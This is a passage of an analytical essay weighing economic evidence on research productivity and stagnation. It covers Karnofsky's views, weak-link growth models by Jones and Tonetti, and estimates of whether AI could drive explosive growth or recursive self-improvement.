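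A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk disputes the evidence. If plant breeders kept producing better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stall, and Bloom's method would count this as a failure of research. The article draws on work by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who count patents instead. They find that the average American firm gets about 50 percent more patents per dollar of research than in 1977, although the data are too noisy to be sure of a rise. Firms also get three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar, defined as those whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

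The stock market value of the average patent has fallen. Other studies cited in the Asterisk article find that less productive firms have been gaining market share from more productive ones, and that firms behind the leaders in their industry no longer catch up as they used to. The article concludes that the problem lies in markets, though it says nobody knows quite why they have got worse.

This could explain part of the recent slowdown, but it doesn't fit Moore's law. The chips reached the market and sold in enormous numbers, yet each doubling still took far more research. Patents are also a different unit from Bloom's ideas. If each patent brings a fixed improvement instead of a fixed percentage, percentage growth can fall even if the number of patents per dollar stays steady. If the article is right, governments might be able to reverse the slowdown by making markets more competitive.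 But it would also weaken the case that a flood of new ideas will cause explosive growth, because those ideas would have to get through the same markets.

### Karnofsky's "stagnation by default"

Karnofsky accepts most of the case for a slowdown. In *One Cold Link*, he recommends Jones's paper and repeats its conclusion that innovation and living standards must eventually stagnate if population does, unless something else supplies more researchers. He believes the leading simple models imply this, but cautions that none of it is "settled science".

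Under the heading "Stagnation by default" in *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky compares innovation to mining, in which people take the accessible ore first. He doubts that a modern Beethoven would stand out as the original did. Better institutions and a healthier scientific culture might help a little, but he expects more from population growth, from opening research careers to people who are now shut out of them, and from AI. The share of people who can become innovators is limited, so in the long run only a growing population or something like advanced AI can sustain innovation. Without one of these, he writes, "we're probably eventually looking at stagnation."

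The Bloom study is therefore weak evidence against Karnofsky, because it undermines the "business as usual" view, which he also rejects. He and the economists who expect stagnation largely agree about what happens while people do the research. Their forecasts differ because he expects machines to take over that research.

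## Could AI reverse the slowdown?

AI that could do people's work would remove the limit on the number of researchers, because a growing economy could build its own workers.

### Workers that output can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out what would happen to growth if machines could replace people. Both were then at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In the notation of the idea equation, their economy is:

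output = Q × K^β

Q is the stock of ideas, and K is the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers. The exponent β measures what more machines achieve without any new ideas. If β is 1, twice as many machines make twice as much. Growth keeps speeding up if

λ / (1 − φ) + β > 1

The first term is the ratio that Jones puts at about a third. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, from the Bloom study. Suppose β is 1 and the economy doubles both its machines and its research effort. Doubling the machines doubles output. Doubling the research effort eventually adds 25 percent to the stock of ideas, since 2^0.32 is about 1.25, so output rises 2.5-fold in total. The economy then has 2.5 times as much to reinvest, and its next expansion is larger still.

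Some shortages would not prevent this. If land or energy ran short, doubling the machines might raise output by only 60 percent (a β of 0.68). New ideas would then just make up the difference, and growth would slow down only if doubling the machines raised output by less than that. So although the estimate implies stagnation when people do the research, it implies an explosion if machines can do all of it.

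Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy that has no new ideas. They estimate that the hardware to do one worker's job would cost about $15,000, based on computing prices at the time and a rough estimate of how much computation a human brain does. At that price, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output could grow more than 30 percent a year just by building more AI workers. This assumes software that is as efficient as the brain and as productive as the average American worker.

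In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments", Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Regulation is one of their main doubts, though they think it would have to be global and lasting to prevent explosive growth. Their models assume that AI can do nearly everything people do.

### The last 1 percent

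In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky regards that assumption as the weakest part of his series. AI might automate 99 percent of research but be unable to run experiments, or have to wait for regulators to approve them. He accepts that the remaining 1 percent could then hold back progress and lead to "dramatically less growth". He also admits that he hasn't explained how AI would automate each step of research, and that the experts whose forecasts he cites may have had a less powerful kind of AI in mind.

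He replies that AI need not automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes. More robots could build more solar panels and computers, which could run more AI, and so on.

This leaves fewer things to automate, but automating them would still be hard. Chipmaking alone depends on some of the most complicated machines in the world, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses those made by the Dutch company ASML as an example of a bottleneck. Karnofsky is also talking here about explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power, which could transform the world (or give dangerous AI a great deal to work with) without a matching rise in measured GDP.

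How much the last few tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and the scarcest ones, which economists call weak links, limit the total, just as a factory with unlimited wheels can't build cars without engines.

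Jones has built a model of the American economy around weak links with Christopher Tonetti, a fellow economist at Stanford. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that GDP then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here is what the formula gives for three cases:

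| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.19 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. The middle column is their rough proxy for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer. Infinite productivity at all of it would make the country only 19 percent richer. In the last column, where people must always do 5 percent of tasks, output rises 3.6-fold, and growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

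A lot depends on σ. Jones and Tonetti note that computers earned about 4.3 percent of business income at the end of the 1990s and earn about 3 percent now, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if σ is below 1, because the price of something abundant then falls faster than its use rises. They also cite estimates of how easily machines replace workers, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, which they treat as an upper limit on σ. This is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't settle whether σ is 0.3 or 0.5. In the last column, the gain is 3.6-fold at 0.3 and 20-fold at 0.5.

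The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, although people whose work AI took over could move to those tasks. If they raised the output of those tasks by a quarter, the gain would be 49 percent instead of 19 percent.

This matters even more for Karnofsky's 99 percent. Suppose research consists of 100 equally important tasks, σ is 0.3, and AI can do 99 of the tasks without limit. If the last task goes no faster than before, like a clinical trial that takes five years however many people work on it, total research rises about 7-fold. But the last task might be laboratory work that more people can speed up. If all the other researchers can move to it, the rise is about 720-fold, according to a formula that Tadepalli (2026) derives in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

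Even the 720-fold increase would not make growth accelerate forever. If λ / (1 − φ) is a third, it would eventually make the stock of ideas about nine times larger than it would otherwise be, and the 7-fold increase would roughly double it. Growth can keep accelerating only if the share of work that requires people keeps shrinking.

### Jones and Tonetti's slow explosion

To estimate how fast that share is shrinking, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several American industries and judge how automated each one was in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over roughly 2 percent of the tasks that people still did.

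The economists combine this with official productivity data and find that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. These improvements raised productivity mainly because people kept automating more tasks. If no further tasks had been automated after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its later TFP growth.

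In the model, new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti project two cases. In the slow case, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the fast case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as those in the computer industry did. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

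If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls in both cases to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the economists assume people improve. That would be close to stagnation in a world full of advanced AI. In the slow case, though, the decline comes so late that for 75 years nobody could tell from the growth figures whether the economy was heading for stagnation or explosive growth.

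The fast case begins with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual trend, so its date of 2060 is not a forecast from today's economy. The slow case depends on ChatGPT's judgement of the rate of automation. If the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The slow case also falls just short of explosive growth, which occurs in the model when its measure of feedback exceeds 1. In the slow case, the measure is 0.95.

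The results have already moved. The January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti had only the historical pattern. In a February talk that Balsinde summarises in *Past Automation and Future AI*, full automation led to infinite income in about two centuries. The March draft added the fast case, and slides that Jones presented in May have newer figures for both:

| Version | Slow case: extra income in 2060 | Fast case: growth in 2040 |
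|---|---|---|
| January | 19% | Not included |
| March | 13% | 9.6% |
| May | 15% | 13% |

A later version lowers σ to 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises the model. Jones seems to have made the same change in his essay. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports that in the published text, replacing half of all inputs to the economy raises GDP by 19 percent, which is what the formula gives with a σ of 0.2. So the same 19 percent gain now requires AI to take over half of the economy instead of a third.

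The slow case has stayed fairly stable while the fast case has got faster. Jones is hardly a stagnationist. He writes in his essay's abstract that it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, and growth rises for decades in both of his simulations.

### Is this a model of AI?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, complains that nothing about the model is particularly "AI" and that a growth economist would have recognised it ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task together, but in practice companies have a strong incentive to aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also counts ideas about AI the same as any others, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. Coey suspects that AI will change the idea equation itself, by helping scientists combine earlier work (a higher φ) and choose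 their experiments better (a higher λ).

The complaint about φ and λ is serious, because Jones and Tonetti keep φ at −2 and λ at 1, the values that fit the past. If AI raised φ to −1, the ratio λ / (1 − φ) would rise from a third to a half. But Coey offers only anecdotes as evidence for such a change. The point about aiming at bottlenecks is weaker than it looks. Companies had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti measured, so the argument works only if AI makes the aiming easier.

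Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" whose numbers grow with investment. These would help a great deal if the remaining bottlenecks were office work, but much less if they were tasks like teaching kindergarten or wiring an old house, which Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades.

The Bayesian Investor post argues that robots will be able to do those tasks. Its author expects them to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and thinks robot software mostly needs more data and computing power, while the remaining problems are ordinary hardware engineering. Once people are no longer the weak links, the author argues, σ won't matter much and growth will depend on things like energy supply. The author expects growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

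This identifies the disagreement well. Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce explosive growth if it assumed full automation in 2030. But the 2030 forecast extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones, and the post supports this with only a couple of examples of dexterous robots. Robots would also have to become cheap and numerous, and people would have to accept them.

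Other recent models suggest that slow automation need not rule out explosive growth. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model machines that learn from the data that production generates. Machines take over the last tasks very slowly, but growth still becomes explosive once the economy can accumulate capital, while wages stagnate. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, by Davidson and colleagues, in which explosive growth can happen despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. These papers show that explosive growth is possible, but not that it will happen soon.

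### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The feedback loop should appear first in AI research, because AI developers can use their own systems to do it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. They calculate that this would require each one-point gain to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that the increase per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and that it has been rising.

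That is slightly too low for a self-sustaining acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues say their calculation is rough. They also warn that AI could become much better at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. Past progress in algorithms relied on growing computing power, and shortages of electricity or money could limit that growth.

Tadepalli, of the research group GovAI, divides the problem into two conditions. AI systems must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, and they must get more research out of the same chips. Each time total research effort doubles, the limit set by human-only tasks and the amount of automated research must both more than double. Using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the first condition and 1.07 for the second, where anything above 1 is enough. The margins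 of error are wide, and 49 percent of the simulations end in an explosion of AI capabilities.

In this model, people always do some of the research, yet an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks fast enough. This helps Karnofsky's argument. But Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which might be the real bottleneck, and the model doesn't cover clinical trials or power stations.

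Together, the two papers weaken the argument for stagnation that assumes advanced AI will never arrive. They do much less to counter the view that it will arrive but be held back by other bottlenecks.

### What productivity figures can tell us

The economist Syverson (2026) thinks it is too early to be certain from productivity figures whether AI has had an economy-wide effect, because AI is new and productivity is hard to measure. But Syverson also thinks AI is plausibly a general-purpose technology like electricity or the computer, and earlier technologies of this kind sped up productivity growth for a time.

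Jones is less encouraged by that history. American growth stayed near 2 percent a year through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Perhaps each invention only kept growth from falling, in which case AI might only delay stagnation by a few decades.

Near-term forecasts also differ a lot. Jones and Tonetti cite two from 2024. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected 0.7. Even the higher figure would be hard to distinguish from a business-cycle recovery in one or two years of data, or from a short boom like the one computers brought.

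In Jones and Tonetti's slow case, output in 2040 is only about 3 percent above trend, so ordinary growth over the next decade would not be evidence against it. The fast case is much easier to test because it requires growth above 6 percent by 2030.
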